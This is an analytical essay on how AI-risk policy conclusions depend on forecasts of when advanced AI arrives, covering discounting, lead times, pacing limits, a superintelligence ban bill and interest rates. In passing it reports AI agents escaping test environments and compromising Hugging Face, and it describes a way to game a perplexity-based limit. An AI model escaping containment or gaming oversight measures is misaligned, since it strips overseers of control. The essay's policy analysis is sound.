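We can test whether a conclusion depends on the date by moving the whole distribution of arrival times from a median of 5 years to a median of 100, while keeping the probability that advanced AI ever arrives fixed, and checking whether the conclusion still follows. The table applies this test with a 95% chance of eventual arrival and a constant hazard rate in the cases where advanced AI does arrive.

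| Chance that advanced AI arrives | Median 5 years | Median 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| within 1 year | 13% | 0.7% |
| within 10 years | 74% | 7% |
| within 50 years | 95% | 30% |
| at any time | 95% | 95% |

A conclusion needs only the eventual claim if it holds in both columns, but it also needs a timing claim if it holds only in the left column. A conclusion that holds in both could still be wrong for reasons unrelated to timing.

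How the forecaster moves the distribution also matters. Multiplying every possible wait by twenty, as in the right-hand column, still leaves a 7% chance of arrival within ten years. Adding 95 years to every date would also give a median of 100 years, but no chance of arrival before the 2120s. If a conclusion holds under the multiplication but not the addition, it depends on a small chance that AI arrives early.

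### "Everyone dies", but when?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, are unusually explicit about separating the two claims. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares write that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point", because companies are trying to build it for profit, AI could automate AI research, and nothing in physics makes silicon minds permanently inferior to biological ones. They spend little time forecasting dates.

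On the book's website, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* treats the arrival of dangerous AI as an easy call and the date as a hard one. Its example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have told it that the first would be ready for testing in six years.

The book's central claim is that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. If that is true, nobody should build it that way, whether they could do so in 5 years or in 100. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI similarly calls it obvious that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. Such advice depends on the eventual claim only because it would be unnecessary if superintelligence could never be built.

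Kraus doubts the conditional itself because he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled how hard alignment is or whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. These doubts are serious, but they apply equally whether a conclusion depends on advanced AI arriving eventually or on when it arrives.

Because the advice is about "current techniques", it becomes less useful the longer superintelligence takes to arrive. If superintelligence is a century away, its builders will probably use methods that nobody has invented yet, and a warning about today's methods could be correct but of little help to them.

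Yudkowsky and Soares also conclude that "humanity should react soon", which doesn't follow from the easy call alone. If superintelligence were certain to take a century and to come with thirty years' notice, people might reasonably wait for the notice. That conclusion therefore needs a further premise: a real chance that AI arrives early, a response that takes a very long time to prepare, or a lack of warning.

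Yudkowsky and Soares mainly contribute the argument that there may be little further warning. They write that "It's not clear how much more warning we're ever going to get", and think there is a strong chance that nobody will know the date until it is too late for the international community to act. The second claim also assumes that an international response would be slow. They give no probability for an early arrival, saying only that it might take another ten years or that a breakthrough might come tomorrow.

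They do offer evidence that forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. They also cite the shift in Metaculus's forecast dates. Such errors are a good reason to distrust a confident long timeline, but we can't tell from them how much probability to move to the next few years.

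With stakes this high, the lack of warning might be enough reason to act now, even without a short timeline. In the right-hand column, the chance of arrival next year is about 1 in 140. Many people would want to act on odds like that if arrival would come without warning and kill everyone. This argument would not work if every date were 95 years later, because people would then be sure of having decades to prepare.

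Kraus finds the lack of warning in the book's story implausible. In the story, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis as soon as its training ends, yet its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus argues that job losses, scams, autonomous weapons and other visible disruptions would probably alarm people first.

Events have partly confirmed his view. AI helped to prove the real Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. By then, OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models because an agent had escaped, and members of Congress had proposed banning superintelligence. These reactions show considerable alarm, but people can be alarmed about AI without knowing how far away superintelligence is. Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that humanity isn't great at responding to shocks.

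Szilard's warning was also more specific about timing than their example suggests. The letter, which Albert Einstein signed, said physicists could almost certainly achieve a nuclear chain reaction "in the immediate future". It described powerful bombs as conceivable but much less certain, and reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had taken over. Szilard could not date the bomb, but he could tell the government that the step before it was close and point to a sign that a rival was already interested. A similar warning about AI would need something comparable, such as evidence that AI will soon be able to automate AI research.

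### The asteroid, the aliens and Mars

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines that a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to say it will arrive in thirty to fifty years, and humanity sends back an out-of-office reply. He also asks whether people who discovered an asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069 would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution.

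Both examples include a date. If the asteroid were due in 2969, a worldwide emergency project would be hard to justify, though it would make sense to keep tracking the asteroid. A real asteroid, 1950 DA, has a chance of well under 1% of hitting Earth in 2880. Astronomers keep measuring its orbit, but nobody is building a spacecraft to deflect it, partly because the probability is low and partly because the date is 850 years away.

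In explaining his asteroid example, Russell argues that the right time to worry about a problem depends on both when it will arrive and how long a solution will take. The example therefore supports early work on a problem fifty years away if that work might take most of the fifty years, but it doesn't show that when the problem will arrive is irrelevant.

In a 2016 TED talk, the writer Sam Harris complained that AI researchers reassure people by saying that superintelligence is 50 or 100 years away, which he called a non sequitur. He argued that people will eventually produce superintelligence if they keep improving their machines, and that nobody knows how long it will take to learn to do that safely.

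Harris is right that a distant date doesn't make a danger unreal. Someone who answers "will this be safe?" with "not for fifty years" has answered a different question. But the time horizon matters when people are deciding how much to do now. Harris's own remark that we don't know how long safety will take is about time, and the longer AI takes to arrive, the more likely the safety work is to be finished first.

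Even if preparation took no time at all, people might care less about a distant benefit. Suppose they discount future benefits at a rate r, and safety work pays off when advanced AI arrives. With a 95% chance of arrival and a constant hazard h in those cases, the average value today of one unit of benefit is

0.95 × h / (h + r)

The hazard is about 14.9% a year for the 5-year median and 0.75% for the 100-year median.

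| Discount rate | Value today, median 5 years | Value today, median 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 3% a year | 0.79 | 0.19 |

Moving the median to 100 years removes about three quarters of the value at a discount rate of 3%, but only about a tenth at 0.1%, in which case Harris is nearly right. Governments often use rates around 3% for roads and dams, partly because they expect people to be richer in future, and partly because the money could have earned a return elsewhere. Neither reason clearly applies to the survival of humanity. The Stern Review of climate economics (2006) used 0.1% for the part of its rate that reflects time alone, to allow for the possibility that humanity will not survive to benefit. Anyone who thinks a death in 2126 is as bad as one in 2031 should use a rate closer to 0.1%.

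Even with a low discount rate, it may be better not to start this year, because researchers who start later know more about the systems they are trying to make safe. Suppose that a year's delay would make their work 5% more useful, but the work is worthless if advanced AI arrives before they begin. With the 5-year median, waiting is worth 1.05 × 0.87, or 0.91 times as much as starting now. With the 100-year median, it is worth 1.05 × 0.993, or 1.04 times as much. So they should start now in the first case and wait in the second, however much they care about the future. Waiting is better whenever the chance of arrival during the year is below about 4.8%.

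The best reading of Andrew Ng's remark about Mars relies on this value of waiting. In 2015 Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared working to stop AI from turning evil with working on overpopulation on Mars. Nobody had landed on Mars, so nobody could tell what an overcrowded colony would need. A colony would also take decades to fill up, giving its inhabitants plenty of time to notice the problem.

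Ng's conclusion fails the invariance test in the opposite direction, because it holds with a 100-year median but not with a 5-year one. It also assumes that the warning will be long and clear, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. Russell replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe or drink there. In his comparison the move is already being planned, so it assumes a fairly early date, just as Ng's assumes a late one.

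Ng's argument has weakened since 2015, even for people who think advanced AI is far off. Researchers now have capable AI agents to study, some of which have escaped from their test environments, so they would learn less by waiting than they would have in 2015.

### Rules that wait for a capability

A government that can't predict when AI will become dangerous can write a rule that takes effect when a dangerous capability appears, rather than in a particular year. People often call this an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, then its developer must have safeguard Y in place before going further.

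Several AI companies have adopted such commitments. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks in which developers specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerably risky without enough safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic training make and use biological weapons. To test for this ability, evaluators can ask novices to simulate the key steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and measure how much the model improves their success.

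The rule passes the invariance test. It may take effect very soon if the median forecast for advanced AI is 5 years away, and it may impose almost no burden for decades if the median is 100 years away. People with very different timelines can therefore agree on it.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits of this kind on 30 November 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company could pass each limit only after showing that it had enough safeguards. Neither principle specifies a year.

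Altman and Brockman suggest measuring how close a model is to a limit by its perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, the same as in a choice among eight equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's loss, which pretraining, the first stage of training, is designed to reduce.

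Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss does not reflect what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. For example, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. A limit on loss would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the time under the limit to find better training methods.

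*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, describes a way to cheat a limit on pre-training perplexity. A company could train a model never to write the letter Z. The model would give every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would look useless, yet it might be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still support the limit as one part of a larger scheme.

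These problems show that a rule that doesn't depend on when advanced AI arrives can still use a measure that does. A limit on perplexity works only as long as perplexity tracks what people are worried about, and the longer advanced AI takes to arrive, the more likely it is that developers will have changed their methods. This has already happened with an older measure, the scale of pretraining. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that governments had based their AI laws largely on that measure just as companies were turning to "reasoning", which makes a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers. If the median forecast puts advanced AI 100 years away, a law should name the dangerous capability and let a regulator keep changing the test.

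Enforcement depends on the date even more. Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to those that did not. Someone has to write the tests, train the auditors and get them access to the companies before the first model reaches the limit. This work is urgent if the median forecast is 5 years away, but if it is 100 years away, auditors hired today would probably retire before they could apply the rule.

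People who want the work done now usually give a date. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. That gives the industry about eighteen months to agree on shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to disclose how they divide their computing power among research, customers and safety, and want an independent auditor to check the figures. They model limits that begin in January 2027.

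In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) gives a reason to hurry that depends on when politicians react to AI, rather than on when AGI arrives. He expects policymakers to want to slow AI down in the near future, because its speed or further accidents will alarm them, and to turn to a flawed method if nobody has developed a good one. This argument could hold even if AGI were a century away, as long as politicians panicked in 2027.

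### When the trigger is a forecast

Some policy triggers can depend on forecasts. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is met if the company either observes or expects AI to greatly speed up AI progress. In a securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models.

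That decision fails the invariance test. If Anthropic had expected the speed-up to be a century away, the same observations would not have met the threshold. Relying on a forecast can help because a company that waits until it observes a dangerous speed-up may have little time left to respond. But outsiders can't check a forecast the way they can check a test result, and a company that wanted to avoid its own safeguards could forecast a later speed-up.

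Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, makes a broader case for slowing down that also depends on the rate of progress. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that risk prevention needed time to keep up. In November, he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that legislation include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

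As a first step, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. This rule has a trigger instead of a date, but its effect still depends on the pace of research. It adds 14 days to a year's work if a company trains one such model a year, but would lengthen the work by almost half if AI research became fast enough to produce a new model every month. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the rule hopelessly inadequate. Even if AI needed six more generations to reach a critical level once it was improving itself, which he considers optimistic, the waiting periods would total 84 days.

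Häggström compares the AI companies to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Amodei wants to slow down, and Häggström wants to stop the car. The comparison depends on timing, because the driver knows that the canyon is near, though not where the edge is. If the canyon were somewhere in the next thousand kilometres, stopping immediately would be much harder to justify, though slowing down might be sensible. Pachocki makes a similar assumption in a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), where he writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

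### The ban bill, clause by clause

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law that combines conclusions of both kinds. Their press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI. Their document *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarises the clauses.

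The main clause forbids anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. If superintelligence is as dangerous as the sponsors believe, this passes the test, since banning something nobody can build yet sacrifices little. But a permanent ban is justified only if no future method will make superintelligence safe, or if people should refuse even safe superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim covers only current techniques. The longer superintelligence takes, the more time researchers have to find a safe method, so permanence is harder to defend with a 100-year median. This objection is less serious because Congress could repeal the ban.

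The definition causes a bigger problem, because half of it covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most writers would call that AGI. Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If so, the sponsors don't need the eventual claim or a forecast, but they do need to show that today's systems are dangerous enough to ban. The other half of the definition avoids this problem because it covers only systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

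The case for pausing advanced AI until a new regulator has set its rules depends much more on the date, because a pause has drawbacks from its first day. If the regulator needs three years, the chance that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in that time is 34% with a median arrival time of 5 years and 2% with a median of 100 years. With the longer timeline, the regulator could write its rules while development continued, unless systems well short of superintelligence were already dangerous enough to justify the pause.

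Some AI systems are dangerous enough to justify at least a regulator. The proposed Cabinet-level agency would monitor leading AI systems and supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown or launching unauthorised cyberattacks. OpenAI's agents had already broken out of their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, before the bill appeared. So the agency would have work to do regardless of when or whether superintelligence arrives. If superintelligence never arrives, the agency would not have to carry out its duty to supervise its destruction.

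The penalties for breaking the ban are up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The case for the penalties depends only on whether the ban is justified, and they impose little burden until someone breaks it.

The last clause commits the United States to seeking international agreements and using measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Agreements can take many years to negotiate and could last for generations, so an early start makes sense for a fairly wide range of dates. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that a safe slowdown would have to last longer than America's lead over China, so it probably requires an agreement. The case for export controls on chips depends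 more on the date, because chips become obsolete within years. Keeping chips made in 2027 out of another country would do almost nothing to prevent superintelligence in 2126.

### Research worth doing at any date

Some safety research is useful now, so that part of its value doesn't depend on when advanced AI arrives. Companies already need to know whether an agent is following instructions, whether it has hidden what it did, and whether it can break out of a test environment. Better monitoring would be useful next year even if superintelligence never came.

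The value of today's safety research for controlling superintelligence may still depend on when superintelligence arrives. Kraus suggests that researchers could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a method tested on AI too weak to kill everyone may fail on AI that is strong enough, just as a spacecraft tested only on Earth may fail near Mars. If they are right, the results may not carry over even if superintelligence arrives soon. They may be even less likely to carry over if it arrives in 2126, because it may have little in common with today's language models.

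A mathematical proof about when one system can check the work of a more capable one would still be true in 2126, whatever the systems were made of. A clear account of what it would mean for an AI to have the right aims would also still hold, though researchers can't be sure that either will be relevant. Research on how to inspect a particular kind of chip for a treaty becomes obsolete when those chips go out of use, so it is worth doing early only if people may need the treaty before then.

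Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies the future of AI, told Fortune (2025) that people should be thinking about AGI even if it emerges much later than the companies predict. For a modest amount of thinking, this holds even if the median forecast puts AGI 100 years away. A few hundred people could work on lasting theoretical problems, the control of present systems and the wording of capability rules, and the effort would be tiny compared with the stakes. A 100-year timeline would not justify an emergency programme that took thousands of scientists away from other work, or a halt to AI research that might otherwise produce new medicines.

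Most people aren't sure which timeline is right, and this uncertainty favours an early start. If waiting makes research 5% more useful each year, as in the example, someone should start now if the chance of arrival within the year is above 4.8%. That chance is 13% with the 5-year median and 0.7% with the 100-year median. A person who gave the short timeline a weight of one third and the long one two thirds would put the chance just above that threshold, so waiting would be better only if they thought the long timeline more than about twice as likely as the short one.

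## Policy and research conclusions that depend on the date

Some projects are useful only if people finish them before advanced AI arrives. A project's lead time, L, is how long it needs before it has its effect. The chance that AGI has not arrived by then is the survival probability S(L). So if a project would be worth V with enough time, its expected value is

V × S(L)

With a constant hazard h, S(L) is exp(−hL). A ten-year project keeps 90% of its value if the hazard is 1% a year, but only 14% if it is 20%. A one-year project keeps 99% at the lower hazard and 82% at the higher one. The ten-year project is therefore the better choice at the lower hazard if it would be about 10% more valuable than the one-year project, but at the higher hazard it would have to be about six times as valuable. A short timeline doesn't rule out slow projects, but they have to be much more valuable than fast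 ones to be worth choosing.

Under the rule, a project is worth nothing if AGI comes first. If the project would instead keep a share k of its value, it is worth V × [S(L) + k(1 − S(L))]. At a 20% hazard, a ten-year project that would keep half its value after AGI is worth 57% of V, compared with 14% under the rule.

The rule also counts the project as a success if AGI never arrives. This makes sense for a pension, which people would still need, but a plan for controlling AGI would be useless, so its value depends on S(L) minus the never-share. Ruth gives a 24% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of 2040, including a 5% chance that it never will. A control plan that takes until then therefore has a 19% chance of being both ready in time and needed by her forecast, and an 89% chance by Olav's.

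### Time to write a book

In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord applies the lead-time rule to his own work. He used to think it was too late to write another book about the risks to humanity's future. A book takes about five years to have a real impact, including the time to find a publisher and a year or more for people to read it. But Ord thinks there is only about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, so a new book would keep 80% of its expected value.

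Someone with Daniel Kokotajlo's median of 2030 would have to cut the value of a book begun in 2026 by slightly more than half. The book could still be the best choice if it were three times as good as anything the writer could finish this year. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

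Ord's examples of slow projects include founding research fields, training students and climbing the ranks of a government. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income and now has over 10,000 members. When he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners. These cases are good evidence that slow projects can have large benefits, but weaker evidence that a project begun today will have time to produce them, because Ord picked projects that did.

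Ord also recommends hedging by putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because people would be least ready for it. He thinks governments and universities hedge too little, while people who already work on AI risk may hedge so much that they are betting on an early date.

He warns officials not to respond to the uncertainty by picking whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. He also warns them against waiting until the date becomes clear, because by then only crude responses may be possible.

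If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects the world to look much as it does now, with the same American president and probably the same leading companies. By 2035 a bubble may have burst and ruined those companies, China may have invaded Taiwan, and unemployment may be above 10%. The technology may also have changed, since nobody had built a large language model nine years before he wrote. He concludes that people should be more open to policies that couldn't pass today, and less willing to compromise their values to please whoever currently runs companies and governments. They should also avoid predictions that would discredit them if AI came late.

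One of Ord's points favours immediate work over slow projects. AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, so an extra person can achieve more today. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance that a slow project will finish too late.

### Early work and late work

Even when there is enough time for a project, people have to decide when to do it. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord 2014) compares an hour of work done now with an hour done shortly before the danger.

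Ord's main reason for doing the work later is that distant dangers are hard to see clearly, which he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safe may discover that another risk was more important, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 might easily be less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later.

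Other kinds of work are better done early. A movement heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort if it changes course sooner. A person who learns a skill early has more years to use it. An hour spent persuading others to join might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research has many stages, each of which has to be finished before the next can start. Ord was least sure about this reason, because the business examples he knew suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

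He advised spending the next decade mostly on changing course, building skills and attracting people, and leaving most of the specialist research until later. He relied on a survey with a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, which was then 26 years away. If the hazard rate is constant, that median implies a rate of 2.7% a year. Suppose a movement's resources grow by 15% a year if it invests them in growth, and become useless once AI arrives. Another year of growth then multiplies their expected value by 1.15 × 0.97, or about 1.12, so growing is better than spending. At a hazard rate of 20% a year, the multiplier is 0.94, and the movement should start spending.

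*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, models how funders should spread their spending over time and argues that they should probably be spending more now. It estimates that funding in the effective altruism movement, which supports much of this work, grew by about 37% a year from 2015 to 2021. If that growth comes from new donors, it isn't a reason for existing donors to save, because the new ones will arrive either way. Savings can also disappear for reasons unrelated to AI. The cryptocurrency exchange behind the FTX Foundation, which the paper mentions as a major funder, collapsed in November 2022.

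### Dividing the effort

One reader replied to Ord in 2014 that an extra researcher would make up a larger share of the total effort if AI arrived in 10 years than if it arrived in 50. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) turned this idea into a model that compares work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years.

Cotton-Barratt assumes that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to within a factor of ten. Each doubling of the total work then adds about the same chance of solving it, so an extra year of work is worth less when more people will contribute. In the model, the value of work on early arrival, relative to work on late arrival, is the product of three ratios. The numbers are median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

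- early arrival is 0.22 times as likely as late arrival
- today's work is 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, because people can see more clearly what it will need
- the problem will receive 10 times as much work in total if AI arrives late

Multiplying them gives 3.3, so an extra year of work on early arrival is worth about three times as much, even though late arrival is much more likely.

This calculation assumes that work done today doesn't attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that adding 1% to the work done so far keeps the total 1% higher from then on. Adding 1% took less work for early arrival, because researchers had done only a third as much on it. The ratio is then 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival.

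The individual estimates varied so much that the calculation that gave 3.3 would give about 0.1 with all the lowest estimates and about 150 with all the highest. So the models are more useful for showing which quantities matter than for giving an answer. Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and suggested separate efforts for each scenario instead of one plan for both.

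The report also suggests why people might neglect unlikely early dates. If AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon, someone who spent twenty years preparing for it will look foolish in 99 cases out of 100.

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt wrote that almost everyone thought AI was much more likely to arrive late. If someone now thinks arrival within 20 years is twice as likely as arrival in the following 50, the same calculations give ratios of 30 and 6, which both favour work on early arrival. But many more people work on early arrival now than in 2015, so the other estimates in the calculations should change too, which would lower both ratios.

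Some readers of Ord's 2026 essay think most people should concentrate on short timelines. They argue that early arrival is more dangerous as well as more neglected, that it is easier to plan for a world like today's, and that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late. They also give early arrival a higher probability than Ord does.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) accepts some of these points but argues that they leave out the value of preventing an AI takeover, which is greater if the future would otherwise go well. It compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. It estimates that a future without a takeover would be worth 30–50% more if the date were 2035 than if it were 2027, mainly because a sudden takeoff in 2027 would make it easier for a few people to seize power. The estimated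 value is lower for 2045 than for 2035, largely because authoritarian governments would have more influence by then.

Someone who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore prefer the 2027 scenario only if they could lower it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. According to the note, experienced researchers who can start immediately may meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027. The note tentatively recommends that people who want to improve a future without a takeover plan for dates like 2045.

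These comparisons leave out how likely each date is, so readers have to weight them by their own timeline probabilities. They are also fragile. According to the note, estimates made on a different day could easily have put 2027 first. Its more lasting point is that the best date to plan for can differ between a researcher and a funder with the same timeline.

### Degrees, chips and pensions

The lead-time rule gives very different results for Ruth and Olav when the payoff is far away. The table shows the chance that AGI will not have arrived by the time a project that starts at the end of 2026 pays off.

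| Project | Pays off by the end of | Ruth | Olav |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year study of current AI systems | 2028 | 90% | at least 99% |
| Doctorate in AI safety | 2032 | 50% | 98% |
| Schooling of a child who has just started school | 2040 | 24% | 94% |
| Pension of someone in their early thirties | 2060 | 12% | 83% |

The value of safety research also depends on how long its results stay relevant. Suppose a study of today's models takes one year and is out of date five years after it starts. It helps with AGI only if AGI arrives between those two points, which has a 45% chance at a constant hazard of 20% a year and a 4% chance at 1% a year. Research on the foundations of the subject might take ten years but never go out of date. It has a 14% chance of being ready in time at the higher hazard and a 90% chance at the lower one. So which project is better preparation for AGI can depend on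 when AGI is likely to arrive.

The value of training new researchers depends heavily on when advanced AI arrives. Forethought considers outreach to school and university students much less valuable if AI automates AI research by 2027 than if it does so in 2035 or 2045. The same goes for backing candidates for junior political offices, who need years to reach influential positions. A doctoral student loses less than the table suggests, because students do useful research before they graduate. But if AI can do that research by 2032, there will be less need for the skills the student has learned.

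The date AGI arrives could determine whether export controls on chips help at all. Controls slow a rival down at first, but they also give it a reason to build its own chip industry. Ord points out that by 2035, China would have had 13 years to do this. Suppose the controls do good if AGI arrives by the end of 2032 and harm if it arrives later. Ruth, who gives each case 50%, should support them if the good is larger than the harm. Olav gives the early case only 2%, so he should support them only if the good is at least 49 times as large as the harm.

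The lead-time rule can be misleading for a bridge. If a bridge takes ten years to build and lasts for sixty, people can expect about 41 years of use before AGI at a hazard of 1%, but only about eight months at 20%. But people will probably still need to cross the river after AGI arrives, so the bridge should keep most of its value. A power station might gain value, because AI needs so much electricity. The value of such projects depends less on when AGI arrives than on what the world will be like afterwards.

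Ruth also can't decide from her timeline alone whether to save more or less for retirement than Olav. If AGI makes everyone rich, people who saved will have gone without things for little benefit, but if it eliminates their wages and the gains aren't shared, savings may be all they have to live on. Parents have an easier decision, since a child who learns to read and get on with others will benefit in either case. A short timeline mainly weakens the case for choosing a long, narrow course of study only for the salary at the end.

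### Interest rates as a forecast

If many people changed their saving because they expected AI to transform the economy, interest rates should change too. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real interest rates (rates after inflation) can therefore show what investors expect. It considers two outcomes: AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, and AI that kills everyone. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or to die soon. When people save less, borrowers have to pay more interest, so both expectations should raise long-term real rates.

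Chow and colleagues find that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real interest rates, using data from inflation-linked bonds in four countries and professional inflation forecasts covering 89 countries. But expected growth has never reached 30% in any of these countries, so applying the result to transformative AI means extrapolating far beyond the data.

A simple version of the argument connects it to hazard rates. Suppose that money has no value to anyone after the transformation, because people either have everything they want or are dead. A bond is then worth paying for only in the cases where the transformation hasn't come before the bond pays out. If a bond pays out after M years and r₀ is what its yearly rate would be without AI, the rate becomes

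r = r₀ + H(M)/M

where H(M)/M is the average hazard over the life of the bond. If Ruth's and Olav's forecasts were about this kind of transformation, a bond that pays out at the end of 2060 would yield about 6.2 percentage points more in a market full of Ruths, and about 0.5 points more in a market full of Olavs.

In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin gives the 30-year real interest rate as 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical range. If investors thought like Ruth, the rate without AI would have to be about −3.5%, which is hard to believe. They could easily think like Olav, because an effect of half a point is hard to separate from other influences on interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that officials at the Federal Reserve, America's central bank,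 have debated AI's effect on rates, and that one of them saw strong downward pressure from tariffs and other fiscal policy.

The argument depends entirely on timing. Halperin's host asked whether interest rates should be very high now, since the universe will eventually run out of usable energy and everyone will die. Halperin answered that this would affect only loans that last until then. Someone could likewise be certain that AI will transform the economy in the twenty-third century without demanding a higher interest rate on a 30-year bond.

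In their original post, Chow and colleagues proposed that rates are low either because transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or because markets are badly underestimating it. Critics have suggested a third explanation, that expecting transformative AI might not raise rates at all.

Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, points out that growth brings new and better goods as well as more of the old ones. If a dollar will buy something very valuable in 2040 that nobody can buy today, people may want to save more, and interest rates could fall.

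Another objection is about who gets the income from AI. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) models households that expect AI to take over their work and the income from that work to go to whoever is wealthy when AI arrives. They compete to build up wealth beforehand, which raises interest rates in the model even more than Chow and colleagues' argument implies. But Blockworks reports that a later paper by Maresca finds the opposite: AI able to automate most labour can lower rates even while growth speeds up. This could happen, for example, if the gains go to shareholders while the people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer and save more.

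Market data also fit the simple argument poorly. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bonds around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their date for AGI earlier. In the simplest model, these falls would mean that investors responded to faster AI progress by expecting slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome.

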